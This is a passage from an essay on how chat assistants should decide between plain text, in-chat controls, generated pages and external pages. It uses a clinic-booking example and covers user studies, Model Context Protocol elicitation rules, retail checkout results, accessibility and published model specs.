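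A sensible default is to use the highest row that can do the job. If the patient with the sore knee only has to choose between three free times, three buttons are enough. If the clinician, the insurance number and the reason for the visit also need checking, a prefilled form shows them together. A patient who wants to compare clinics by journey time from both home and work may need a page that doesn't exist yet, which the assistant would have to generate. Someone with forty holiday photographs to crop should open a photo editor, which has batch tools and an undo history.

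The order has exceptions. A generated page that takes two minutes to appear can interrupt the user more than a familiar website where they are already logged in. Newer products also make the rows less distinct. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), outside services have been able to show panels and forms beside a ChatGPT conversation since late September 2026. In October, the company added a feature that lets GPT-6 choose between plain text, visuals and small tools such as bill splitters. A clinic's own form can now open next to the chat, which makes a handoff much less disruptive.

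Even small controls can hinder a conversation. Xie and Xie describe a test of GenerativeGUI, which creates new controls at each turn of a chat to help users answer clarifying questions. The controls reduced mental effort and completion time compared with text alone, but they could make the exchange less effective when they offered too few options. An assistant that shows a row of appointment times should therefore also let users ask for a different time, and the text box is enough for this.

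### Turning phrases into sliders and menus

Buttons work well when the options are separate, but many requests are a matter of degree. A patient who asks for a "slightly less formal" letter to an employer may need several attempts to get the right tone. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns such phrases into controls. In a request for a funny blog post in three paragraphs, "funny" becomes a slider and "three paragraphs" becomes a counter with plus and minus buttons. A request to compare prices becomes a menu that also offers other topics, such as design, and "add a table" becomes an on/off switch.

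The menus and counters simply replace words in the request. The sliders and switches work on the model's word choices. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each token *x*, the system compares the probability with the phrase in the request and without it:

*F*(*x*) = log *p*(*x* | with phrase) − log *p*(*x* | without phrase)

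It then multiplies this difference by the slider's value, λ:

log *p*<sub>λ</sub>(*x*) = log *p*(*x* | without phrase) + λ*F*(*x*)

The phrase has no effect at λ = 0 and its ordinary effect at λ = 1. The slider goes up to 3, so if "funny" makes a word twice as likely at λ = 1, it makes the word eight times as likely at λ = 3, before the system rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The method needs no extra training, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model they could run themselves.

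An alternative is to write the setting into the request, for example "formality: 2 out of 7". In a test on 100 writing requests, another model used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly each quality came through. When settings were written into the request, raising a setting by one point raised the rating by an average of 0.32 points, compared with 0.61 for the new method. A perfectly calibrated control would raise it by 1 point.

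Twelve people then tried to reproduce target texts, such as an email in a given tone and format, with the new system and with an ordinary chat. Of the four qualities each text required, people achieved an average of 3.61 with the controls and 3.31 with chat. The gain is modest, and some of it may have come from the system's other features, which suggested preferences and kept a visual history of drafts. Eight of the twelve said plain prompting was often better for simple, well-defined tasks. Sliders accounted for 86% of all adjustments, while people mostly set menus and switches only once.

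A slider is only useful if moving it changes what its label promises. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested this with five versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific questions, written for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at increasing the jargon, but the amount rose at every step for only 46% of the questions. That is far better than random ordering, which would achieve this less than 1% of the time, but a user would still often move the slider and get the opposite of what they wanted. The number of facts rose at every step for only 33% of the questions. The "complexity" slider controlled length much more reliably, with DeepSeek-V3.1 writing a longer answer at every step for 99% of the questions.

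Spacing the levels further apart, from a child to an expert, did not solve the problem. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In a separate study, 13 of the 16 people who tried a version of the slider appreciated its flexibility, though ten wanted more distinct levels. A designer should check that each setting has the promised effect before offering it, and use two or three clearly different options if five are hard to tell apart.

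### A fixed library or a newly written page

A model can add structured components to a chat in two main ways. It can choose them from a library that developers have built, or it can write the code for a whole page.

*shinygenui* (Xiao, 2026) describes a small example of the library approach, a package for building data applications in the programming language R. The developer lists the available components and the values each accepts. When a user asks for a chart, the model picks a component and fills in its values, and the package checks them before anything appears. If the model names a column that isn't in the data, the package returns an error so that the model can try again. Once the chart is on the screen, ordinary software runs it, so dragging a slider redraws the chart without waiting for the model.

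The library approach is also more secure. As Xie and Xie point out about Google's A2UI, the model sends only a description of the components, so the chat application doesn't have to run code from an outside source. But the approach is less flexible, because the model can show only components that a developer has added. A clinic's library might contain a calendar, a map and a list of doctors but no outline of a knee on which to mark the pain.

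A model that writes the whole page could draw the knee, but it could also draw a "Book" button that doesn't book anything. Chen and colleagues' system produces only the part of a page that runs in the user's browser, so a booking page it made would not connect to the clinic's calendar. The system is partly a compromise between the two approaches, since the model writes new code but can reuse ready-made parts such as maps, calculators and charts.

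For each request, the system also has a model write a scoring guide and use it to rate several candidate pages out of 100. It then revises the best one until a page scores at least 90 or five rounds have passed. Evaluators preferred the full system to a version with a generic scoring guide and no revision by 78% to 17%. But revision is the main reason a page can take several minutes to generate.

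Neither approach guarantees that the model will choose the control people want. Liu, Sra and Xiao (2026), in *ALIGNUI*, asked ten people which controls they preferred for adjusting a photograph's lightness, saturation and hue, with separate choices for predictability, efficiency and ease of exploring. GPT-4o's choice matched the most popular one in only four of the nine combinations. In two of the mismatches, it chose a control that participants had not been offered, so the comparison is slightly unfair. For the most efficient way to adjust hue, five people picked preset buttons and nobody picked GPT-4o's choice, a text field. Giving the model examples of other users' preferences improved the match in a later test with 72 people.

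A fixed library of components is better for a clinic, a bank or any other service with a limited set of tasks, because a missing component usually does less harm than a button that doesn't work. Newly written pages make more sense for explanations and one-off comparisons, which vary too much to prepare for and where the user can ignore a poor result.

### Google's study of generated pages

The best-known evidence for generated pages comes from Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), in *Generative UI*. Their system at Google gives a model search and image tools and detailed instructions, then automatically repairs some problems in its code. They randomly sampled 100 requests from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and removed eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. For each remaining request, they prepared a generated page, plain text, formatted text of the kind chatbots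 usually produce, and the top Google Search result. They also paid freelance web developers $100 to $130 per request to build a custom website, which typically took three to five hours.

Two people compared each pair of results and could choose either result or neither. The researchers converted these ratings into Elo scores, which are used in chess to rank players by whom they beat. On the usual scale, a result that scores *d* points higher than another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons.

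| Format | Elo score | Raters preferred the generated page | Raters preferred this format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website by a human expert | 1800 | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Generated page | 1736 | – | – |
| Formatted text | 1438 | 82.8% | 13.9% |
| Top search result | 1352 | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain text | 1174 | 97.0% | 3.0% |

The generated page's 298-point lead over formatted text implies that it should win about 85% of the time, which is close to the actual result. Raters preferred it to formatted text by an even larger margin, 90.5% to 6.5%, on a second set of 100 requests that the researchers chose themselves. The random sample is better evidence because many of the chosen requests, such as a map of the world or a drawing game for a ten-year-old, suit a visual page.

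Page quality depended heavily on the model. On the LMArena requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite produced errors in 60% of its pages and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 29%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 produced none. Elo scores rose from 1183 for the weakest model to 1707 for Gemini 3. On the second set of requests, both Gemini 2.0 models produced errors in at most 1% of pages, so a low error rate on easy requests may not carry over to harder ones. Leviathan and colleagues still list occasional coding errors as a limitation, and a page without coding errors can contain factual ones.

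The study's main weakness is that it ignored waiting time. A page often took a minute or two to generate, but raters saw finished pages, so their ratings only show which result people prefer when both are ready at once. In the earlier booking example, a good form saved 78 seconds, before subtracting the time needed to switch to it. A 90-second wait would cancel that saving, so the page wouldn't be worth generating even if the assistant were certain it was better. Showing the page as the model writes it cuts the wait by about half. With a 45-second wait, the assistant would need to be at least 72% sure that the page was better. The wait matters much less to someone who will spend half an hour exploring the page.

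The study also didn't test when a page is unnecessary. An early version of the system's instructions told the model to build an interactive application even for "what's the time?", which a short sentence could answer.

### A closer result on people's own requests

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025 with 100 requests that Claude 3.7 wrote, ten on each of ten topics. Half were short and half detailed. They recruited 428 people in the United States, all regular chatbot users with degrees. Three people judged each pair of results, and the majority decided.

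The generated interface beat Claude 3.7's chat reply in 84% of cases and lost in 12%. Against GPT-4o's chat replies, it won in 69% and lost in 30%. The Claude comparison may understate how well chat performs, because 26% of Claude's replies also included a separate document or small application. The researchers kept only the text, which may have left some replies incomplete.

Much of the overall preference for the generated interface may reflect how it looked. Against GPT-4o, evaluators preferred its appearance by 80% to 13%, but preferred it for completing the task efficiently by only 54% to 41%. Evaluators who commented on credibility also mostly favoured the generated interface, although many acknowledged that both answers were reasonable. A neat layout can make the same information seem more trustworthy, which is a problem if the information is wrong.

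| Subject | Generated interface preferred |
|---|---|
| Data analysis and visualisation | 93.8% |
| Language translation | 87.5% |
| Business strategy and operations | 87.5% |
| Education and career development | 83.3% |
| Academic research and writing | 79.2% |
| Content creation and communication | 75.0% |
| Digital marketing | 75.0% |
| Software operations and cloud computing | 75.0% |
| Web and mobile development | 70.8% |
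| Advanced AI and machine learning | 50.0% |

Because there are so few requests per subject, the most informative comparison is between the top and bottom rows. Chen and colleagues suggest that text still works well for mathematical explanations, which readers follow in sequence, while data analysis benefits from a layout that shows many values at once.

In a follow-up experiment more relevant to everyday use, 76 people each supplied five requests they would typically make and compared the two formats on them. Participants preferred the generated interface for 50.8% of the 380 requests and chat for 41.1%, and the rest were ties. That is a lead of only 37 requests, though the researchers call it a clear advantage. Personal taste also played a large part. About 30% of participants preferred the generated interface for at least four of their five requests, 18% preferred chat as consistently,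 and the remaining half varied by request.

The difference between 84% and 50.8% has several possible explanations. People know what they need from their own requests, and those requests included personal and emotional matters as well as planning and shopping. The system also built an interface for every request, even when a sentence would have been enough. Chen and colleagues suggest adding a step that decides whether interaction is needed, which might have lowered the system's 41.1% loss rate.

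Neither study measured task completion, so they are good evidence that people like generated interfaces but weak evidence that people accomplish more with them. Chen and colleagues' figures also come from models well behind today's best. A new study might find better pages and shorter waits, but also better chat replies.

### Forms in the chat and pages outside it

Many assistants connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out how a service may request information from the user. In the clinic example, the service is the clinic's booking system, and the chat application passes messages between it and the patient. The booking system can request a form inside the chat or send the patient to an external page.

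The forms are deliberately simple. A field can hold text, a number, a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list, and the service can supply default values for the chat application to fill in. Users can't add or remove rows, so a series of six physiotherapy sessions would need six separate fields. A date field has a required format but no earliest or latest date, so a list of free appointments is safer than an open date field. Users must be able to review and change their answers before sending the form, or refuse to send it.

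The service must not use a form to ask for passwords, access keys or payment details. The chat application receives whatever the user types into a form and may log it, and the model may read it too. An external page keeps this information between the user and the service. The original standard had only forms. In *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*, Barbettini and Dawson proposed external pages for passwords, payments and permission to use other accounts. If the clinic wants a deposit, the process works as follows.

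1. The booking system sends the chat application a web address and a message explaining why the patient needs to open it.
2. The chat application shows the patient the full address and asks for permission to open it. It may not load the page in advance.
3. If the patient agrees, the page opens in a browser window that neither the chat application nor the model can read.
4. The patient pays on that page.
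5. The chat application repeats the original booking request, and the booking system checks its own records to see whether the payment has arrived.

When the patient agrees in the third step, the chat application sends the booking system the answer "accept". This means only that the patient was willing to open the page. An assistant that takes it to mean the payment went through could confirm an appointment that doesn't exist.

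The link to the clinic's website must not contain personal information, such as the patient's name and symptoms, because other people or programs may see the web address. It also must not automatically log in whoever opens it. The booking system can save the details from the chat and load them after the patient logs in. It also has to check that the person who opens the page is the one who made the request. Otherwise an attacker could start a request, trick someone else into opening the link, and gain access to that person's account.

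Some chat applications can't open external pages this way. In that case, Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard with similar rules, forbids an assistant from using a form instead. The assistant must find another safe method or abandon the task. This can be frustrating, but typing a card number into the chat would expose the information the rule protects.

The ban covers only secrets and credentials, so a clinic can still ask about symptoms in an ordinary form. A clinic that wants to keep medical details from the chat company has to decide on its own to use the external page.

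### Buying inside ChatGPT or on the shop's website

Payments are also a commercial test of whether people prefer to stay in a chat. In October 2025, Walmart (2025) announced that customers could soon buy its products in ChatGPT through OpenAI's Instant Checkout. According to The Paypers' *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*, the trial began that November with about 200,000 products.

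Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart's conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was three times lower inside ChatGPT than when shoppers went to Walmart's website. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, gave the figure to *WIRED*. Walmart has since moved to putting its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, with customers completing their purchases on Walmart's site.

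This is the best available figure, but it doesn't come from a randomized experiment, and Danker didn't say how many shoppers or sales it covers. People who click through to a shop's website may already be more determined to buy. The products may also have differed, and Walmart has a commercial interest in keeping customers on its own site. Still, a threefold difference is large, and it led Walmart to abandon the trial.

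In Beam's survey experiment, by contrast, sending teachers to an outside website drove many of them away. Those teachers had no reason to value the unfamiliar site, whereas many Walmart customers probably already have a Walmart account with a saved card and address, and they can see their whole basket before paying. A handoff is therefore likely to work best when the other site already has the user's details and offers something the chat lacks. For example, a patient might happily move to their regular clinic's booking page but give up on a new clinic's page if they first had to create an account.

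Retailers drew different conclusions. In March 2026, Gap said it would let customers buy its products directly within Gemini, while Shopify announced that merchants could sell through AI chats and keep the checkout on their own sites. Gap's results would be a useful comparison, particularly if they covered similar products and customers.

### When the new interface fails

Losing the user's work is perhaps the most annoying failure because it can happen even when every part works. Xie and Xie note that pages opened through MCP Apps last for only one turn of the conversation, so a patient might filter a list of clinics to those with evening hours, ask whether the nearest one has parking, and then get a new list without the filter. Xiao's package has a smaller version of this problem, since it can restore a saved interface but the sliders return to their starting positions.

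Xie and Xie propose keeping one page open throughout the task and updating it after each message or click. The model would also receive every click as data, such as "show only clinics open after six", so the patient could refer to "the second one" without explaining which list they mean. They tried their system on example tasks but did not test it with users. A simpler application can get much of the benefit by saving the user's choices outside the page and applying them whenever it builds a new page.

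The assistant should keep a text answer ready to show if a generated page doesn't load, and it should remove any button that isn't connected to a working service. Google's instructions to its model include a similar rule against placeholder controls. Automatic checks can find code that crashes, but they may miss a "Book" button for a clinic appointment that turns green without making a booking. For actions like this, the assistant should report success only after the clinic's system confirms it.

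Dead links are harder to catch in advance because, under the Model Context Protocol, the chat application can't load an external page before the user agrees. The clinic's system should therefore check its own links. If the page still fails to open, the chat application should let the patient try again or cancel. The assistant should keep the booking details so that it can offer another way to book, such as the clinic's telephone number, without asking for them again.

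## How firmly an assistant should redirect

Even when an assistant has found a better interface for a task, it may be wrong to push the user towards it. If a patient is arranging appointments by typing without trouble, mentioning a calendar does little harm, but refusing to discuss appointments outside it does a good deal. So the assistant has to decide whether to mention the calendar and, if so, how firmly to direct the patient to it.

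### Why speak up, and why hold back

The main reason for an assistant to mention a structured interface is that people can't choose a tool they don't know about. A receptionist asked about one day after another would probably turn the screen round so the patient could see the clinic's calendar. An assistant that knows about the calendar but keeps answering questions about one day at a time serves the patient badly.

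Respect for autonomy is a reason to tell users about a structured interface, though people usually cite it as a reason to leave them alone, because someone who types only because the page offers nothing but a text box hasn't chosen conversation over a calendar.

Many people choose conversation deliberately. They may find forms stressful, be walking down a street, or want to think aloud, and the assistant usually can't tell. It can also misjudge the task. If a patient asks about appointments on Thursday and then Friday, the assistant might send them to a calendar when their next question may be whether a physiotherapist is the right person to see.

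Microsoft's Office Assistant, a cartoon paperclip that arrived with Office 97, is the standard example of how this goes wrong. It popped up with offers of help, most famously when someone began a letter. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP and dropped it from Office 2007. Its guess about the task was often right, but people who had written hundreds of letters didn't need help with another. Confidence about what the user is doing is therefore not enough to justify an offer.

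Repeating an offer to switch to a structured interface makes matters worse, and each offer is less likely to succeed than the last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a calendar would suit half of all patients. Those patients have an 80% chance of accepting each offer, and the rest never accept. The first offer succeeds 40% of the time. If the patient ignores it, the chance that a calendar would suit them falls from 50% to 0.1/0.6, or 17%, so a second offer succeeds only 13% of the time. A third succeeds 3% of the time. The assistant should offer again only if something has changed, for example if the patient now wants to compare two weeks. If the patient explicitly declines, it should stop offering for that task.

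These objections apply mostly to redirecting users forcefully or often. They apply much less to ending a useful answer with one short suggestion, because it takes only a second or two to read.

### Four degrees of firmness

| Degree | What the assistant does | When this is justified | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Adds a sentence about the other interface to a normal answer | The evidence is weak, or the user would have to leave the chat | Says that the clinic's website has a map of its branches |
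| Offer | Shows a button that opens the interface | The task has several fields or options, and the user can easily ignore the button | Puts a "Show the week" button under a list of free times |
| Default | Opens the interface without asking, with an easy way back | The evidence is strong, or a mistake would do real harm, and returning loses nothing | Shows the prefilled booking for a final check |
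| Refusal | Declines to do a step in the chat and says where to do it | The chat is unsafe for that step, or the assistant cannot do it | Sends the patient to a payment page for the deposit |

How firmly an assistant should redirect a user depends on both the strength of the evidence that another interface would be better and how easily the user can undo the redirect. If it is easy to undo, the assistant needs less evidence. For example, it can open a calendar under the conversation by default on fairly modest evidence. But it should rarely do more than offer to send the user to a site that requires a login, even when the site is clearly better.

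A way back to the conversation only helps if people can see it and don't lose their work by using it. People tend to stay with the default a designer has set, even when it doesn't suit them. If a patient closes the form and starts typing to the assistant again, it should still have the details from the form.

Dizon and colleagues built an application with a default redirect. When the chat assistant completed an action, such as updating a profile, the application automatically opened the page that showed the change. Users could then check the result themselves instead of trusting the assistant's message. This kind of redirect interrupts very little because it comes after the user has got what they asked for. The experiment didn't include a version without the redirect, so how much it helped is unknown.

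Refusing to handle a request in the chat is the only degree of redirection that takes a choice away from the user, so it needs a stronger reason than saving them a minute. Protecting passwords and card numbers is a good enough reason, and so is being unable to do the task, for example because the assistant has no access to a clinic's booking system. Even then, the assistant should refuse only that step and keep answering questions about the deposit or the appointment. It shouldn't say that it can't take a booking in the chat when it can, even if the form would work much better.

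### A good message and a bad one

Suppose a patient has asked about free times on Thursday, then on Friday, and now on Monday. The clinic's calendar can open inside the chat. The pattern suggests that the patient wants to compare days, but it isn't conclusive, so an offer is the right degree. A good version might read:

> Monday has 9:20 and 16:40 free. If you'd like to compare days, I can show the whole week here and you can choose a time from it. Or name another day and I'll check that.
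>
> [Show the week]

A bad version might read:

> It looks like you're trying to book an appointment! You can continue in our online portal, which is faster and easier.

In the good message, the assistant answers the question first, so the patient loses nothing by ignoring the rest. It also gives a reason the patient can judge (comparing days) and makes clear that typing still works. In the bad message, the assistant withholds the answer and promises a speed that depends on whether the patient has an account. The last sentence is in effect a refusal, although the assistant could have continued. The assistant also doesn't say whether the portal will have the details the patient has already given.

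The good message would become a bad one if the assistant repeated the offer in every reply. After the first time, the button can stay on the screen without any text.

### What people choose when they have both

In the experiment by Dizon and colleagues, 25 students could use the chat assistant or the ordinary controls as they liked. Another 25 had both but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible, and 23 had only the controls. Students with the assistant sent it an estimated 0.25 to 0.39 messages per task, depending on the type of operation, so most tasks probably involved no chat.

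Those few messages still saved clicks, because one request could replace finding the right page, opening a record and changing it. Students averaged 10 clicks per task with only the controls, 8 when free to use either and under 6 when told to prefer the assistant. Dizon and colleagues conclude that designers should make a single request quick to state and check, and focus less on sustaining a long conversation.

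They also advise against making chat the default, arguing that if a direct instruction couldn't produce uniform use, a default won't either. That inference is shaky because people can ignore an instruction by doing nothing, but have to act to leave a default. The large differences in how much individual students used the assistant are a better argument. If people vary this much, any default will be wrong for many of them, whether it opens a chat window or a form.

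However, these students started in a web application with the controls in front of them, while an assistant's users start in a chat. Some of the students' preference for controls may just be a tendency to stick with the interface they started in, and the same tendency would lead an assistant's users to keep typing. The students were also undergraduates, probably more comfortable with software than most people, and the researchers didn't ask them why they chose as they did.

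People who stay in the chat should not get weaker protection. Because students didn't avoid using the assistant for deletions, Dizon and colleagues recommend that the chat have previews, confirmation steps and undo at least as strong as those in the ordinary controls.

### Suggestions that stay out of the way

*Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (Huang and Narechania, 2026) presents WebSeek, a browser extension for collecting information from web pages into tables and charts. Users can edit the tables directly or give instructions in a chat. The AI also makes unprompted suggestions, which are meant to offer better ways of working without getting in the way. Small suggestions appear where the user is working, such as a preview of the next few table rows that the user can accept with the Tab key. Larger ones, such as joining two tables, appear in a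 side panel once the user has been idle for more than five seconds.

Four rules keep these suggestions deferential:

- If the user is typing or working on the same item, WebSeek drops the suggestion there.
- WebSeek does not change anything outside the user's view without asking first and offering to show it.
- An indicator shows when the AI is working, and a small notice appears when it has something to suggest.
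- Older suggestions in the side panel disappear when the user's aim seems to have changed, for example after a new instruction in the chat.

All four also apply to redirects. A calendar shouldn't open while the patient is mid-sentence, and an offer to compare clinics should disappear once the patient has booked one.

Huang and Narechania watched 15 students use WebSeek to check a claim about Olympic medals and to choose a computer monitor. They rated the suggestions in the table 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and those in the side panel 3.4. Usage differed far more than the ratings did, with students accepting suggestions in the table in 24 of the 29 recorded sessions and suggestions from the side panel in only four.

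Students who already had a plan saw no need for the side panel, and some said that checking it took too much attention. One looked at it only when already about to write to the AI. Others found its suggestions trivial, such as an offer to sort a table they could sort themselves in a few clicks. Inaccurate suggestions are unlikely to be the main reason for these reactions. In a separate test, reviewers judged 97% of the suggestions applied by a simulated user to be correct, although they checked only whether each suggestion matched its description, not whether a real user would want it.

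Counting clicks may also understate the value of a suggestion. Some students read a suggestion and then did what it proposed by hand, or used it to think about their next step. Similarly, a patient who ignores a button for the clinic's website may visit the site that evening.

The two kinds of suggestion differed in size and timing as well as position, so the study can't show that the side panel was the problem. The study also didn't include a version of WebSeek without the four rules. Still, the results suggest that an assistant can be so polite that users don't notice its offer. An offer to redirect probably belongs directly under the answer, where the user is already reading. A user's silence after an offer in a side panel is also much weaker evidence of refusal than silence after an offer in the reply.

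### Who may lose from a redirect

A form can shut out people who have trouble reading, because it requires them to read labels and understand categories. In one trial, conversational search helped people with low literacy find health information, which suggests that an assistant should be slow to move such users to a form. But a text chat also requires reading, and usually more writing than a form.

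Medhi, Gautama and Toyama (2009), in *A comparison of mobile money-transfer UIs for non-literate and semi-literate users*, tested text menus, a spoken dialogue and a multimedia interface on mobile phones in India. People strongly preferred both alternatives to the text menus. They completed more tasks with the multimedia interface, but they were faster and needed less help with the spoken dialogue. Since neither was better on every measure, an assistant would do better to consider how much reading and writing each option requires. A page with pictures and recorded speech may suit someone better than typing, while a form full of medical terms may be worse than either.

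Disabled users also differ in which kind of interface suits them. A blind person using a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud, can usually follow a plain text reply, but a generated page may have buttons with no labels to read out. Someone with a tremor may find a slider very hard to set, and the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, require an alternative to dragging in most cases. But typing can be just as hard for the same person, who might prefer three large buttons. Someone with a poor memory may also do better with a form that keeps every answer in view.

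An assistant shouldn't guess a disability from how someone writes. It can let people choose text, speech or buttons once, and remember that choice. Every control should also have an equivalent in words, so that a patient can reply "the second one" instead of pressing a button.

An assistant on a device with only a speaker and a microphone can't display a structured interface. It can send a link to the user's phone, but the user may be using speech because their hands are busy or they can't see a screen. Ten appointment times are hard to remember when read aloud, so it is better to read out two or three and ask whether to continue.

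For all of these people, an unsuitable mention or offer is a small nuisance. A form that opens automatically can leave them stuck if they can't find the way back, and a refusal can stop them from finishing the task. Before refusing a step, an assistant should have another route to suggest that doesn't depend on the same abilities, such as the clinic's telephone number.

### What the provider stands to gain

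A company that measures success by how much people use its product has a reason to keep them talking to its assistant, even when a structured interface would suit them better.

*Should AI Be Addictive?* (Battelle, 2026) discusses a leaked memo in which a Microsoft vice president described the aim of making people "addicted" to Scout, the company's new AI assistant. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly rejected this as "absolutely a non goal", and the head of communications said the company wanted to give people time back. The memo wasn't about redirects, but a team trying to make people addicted to its assistant would have little reason to send a patient to a clinic's website, even if the patient could book there in half the time.

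A company can also profit from redirecting too much. If a booking service pays for each patient who arrives, the assistant's owner gains from sending people there even when one more message would have finished the job. Retailers, who receive the redirected users, have the same interest, as Walmart did in moving purchases back to its own site. Because companies can profit from redirecting either too much or too little, the number of redirects alone is weak evidence of whether an assistant is acting for its users, and the choice of destination is better evidence. If a partner pays for referrals, the assistant should say so and still show a suitable alternative that doesn't pay.

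Generated interfaces also affect the websites that supply their information. Newton (2026), in *What Google and Reddit's bad days have in common*, reports that AI search is severely reducing traffic to Reddit. A generated page could do the same to a site that compares clinics if it puts the clinic hours and reviews the site publishes into a table, leaving users no reason to visit. This extrapolates from search answers, and a small one-off tool may divert very little traffic. But if the comparison site loses its income and stops updating, later users will get worse tables. Linking each fact to its source helps a little. When the original site also does the job better, sending users there helps both them and the site.

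### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Two major developers publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. Neither description appears to contain a rule about when to move a user from conversation to a form, a generated page or another website, but both contain relevant general principles.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it to volunteer information that the user would probably want, unless something outweighs this. That supports at least mentioning a better tool. The constitution also tells Claude not to optimise for engagement or reliance, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, because talking to them does people good. It asks Claude to respect people's right to decide things about their own lives, which counts against forcing a redirect on someone who wants to keep talking. A company that builds a product on Claude can restrict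 what Claude does, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier "non-beneficial" is sensible, since twenty turns spent deciding about surgery may be worthwhile. But somebody still has to judge which time is beneficial, and the company has an interest in the answer. The Model Spec also covers only the model, not the whole product, so a product team could put a partner's booking panel beside the chat without involving the model.

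In the March account, format is a default that users can change explicitly or through their behavior. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October rewrite went further. It retired most of the detailed guidance on style, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. A patient who keeps typing instead of using a row of buttons has shown such a preference, and the assistant could reasonably stop showing the buttons. But sending the patient to another website is more than a matter of style, because it can expose personal details and lose work.

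OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgment where instructions don't explicitly address a situation. One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the risk of paternalism. The model may raise considerations the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. Mowshowitz also reports that the model should check with the user about new opportunities they might want.

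Together, these passages are more consistent with offering a redirect than with staying silent or switching the user automatically. They don't specify how strong the evidence for a redirect should be, how often the assistant may offer one, or what to do when the provider earns money from the destination. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. A redirect to an interface only slightly better than chat would be a hard case.

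Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules for its models are defaults that developers and users can change, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow them. A clinic could instruct its assistant to open the booking form in the first turn, whatever the patient seems to prefer. For now, how firmly the assistant redirects patients depends mainly on the clinic's instructions and the model's training.

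## Training an assistant to choose the interface

A clinic can write a rule for predictable cases, such as sending every deposit to a secure page. But a rule can't cover every way a patient might ask for an appointment, so a developer has to train the model to make many of these choices itself.

### Intelligent UI

The clearest example in a widely used product is Intelligent UI, the ChatGPT feature that lets GPT-6 choose the format of its answers. According to OpenAI's release notes, paying users began getting it on 7 October 2026, and free users got it the next day with a smaller model. It isn't available with the slowest and most thorough reasoning option, which runs on GPT-6 Astra.

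Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026) describes some of OpenAI's examples. A request for a Sunday roast produces a recipe with a guest-count control that recalculates the shopping list. A question about bicycles produces a diagram with parts the user can tap. The model builds these answers from what OpenAI calls "a library of native, streamable components", and a compiler draws each component while the model is still writing.

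OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone*, says training covered how to use the library and how to judge when interactivity helps and when text is enough. The company evaluated answers for clarity, usefulness and completeness, and admits the model's design judgment still needs work. Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, reports that the models were "pretrained on" the library. Pretraining usually means the first and largest stage of training, but the word may be used loosely here, since a model could also learn a set of components later.

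OpenAI does not appear to have published the training examples, its method for scoring the choice of format, or how often the model chooses badly. It is also unclear whether the scoring penalized interactive answers for waiting time, since an answer can be clear, useful and complete but still take longer to use than a sentence.

The product gives users two ways to correct the model. Wheatley reports that they can ask for a more interactive version of any answer, and Digital Matters reports that they can switch to a simpler style on the web. Both could provide training data, since a request for an interactive version suggests that the model should have redirected the user, and a switch to the simpler style suggests that it redirected too often without need. But most people probably never touch such a setting, so a developer who relied on these signals would learn mainly from the users with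 the strongest opinions.

### Instructions and classifiers

The easiest way to influence the model's choice of interface is to write instructions that the application gives it with every conversation. OpenAI's design guidance for ChatGPT apps shows what such a rule might look like, although it is written for developers, not the model. It recommends a card inside the conversation for a single action or decision, such as confirming a booking, and advises against repeating the card's content in the text below it.

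A clinic might tell its assistant to show the weekly calendar once a patient has asked about two different days, and otherwise to answer in text. This takes no training data, though the clinic should still test the rule on a few dozen real conversations. The rule can fail in cases its writer didn't foresee. For example, someone who asks about Monday for herself and Friday for her son has mentioned two days but doesn't want to compare them. Adding an exception would fix that, but once there are thirty exceptions, the model will probably miss some, and it will be hard to predict how they combine.

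Developers can use a separate classifier to choose the interface, instead of leaving the choice to the model that writes the replies. The classifier is a smaller program that reads the conversation and estimates the probability that a structured interface would serve the user better. Ordinary code then compares this probability with a threshold, much as the TOOT telephone system did with a rule based on one measurement.

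1. Collect conversations and cut each one off at a point where the assistant could have redirected the user.
2. Label each point according to whether a redirect would have helped.
3. Train the classifier to predict the label from the conversation up to that point.
4. Check its probabilities on new conversations. Of the cases it puts at 70%, about 70% should turn out to need a redirect.

Classifiers often fail the last check because developers collect equal numbers of conversations that do and don't need a redirect, although one kind is much rarer in practice. Suppose half the training examples need a redirect but only 10% of real conversations do. An output of 80% then means odds of 4 to 1, which the developer has to multiply by the real starting odds of 1 to 9 to get 4 to 9, or 31%. The threshold in the earlier booking example was 42%, so only the uncorrected classifier would have redirected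 this patient.

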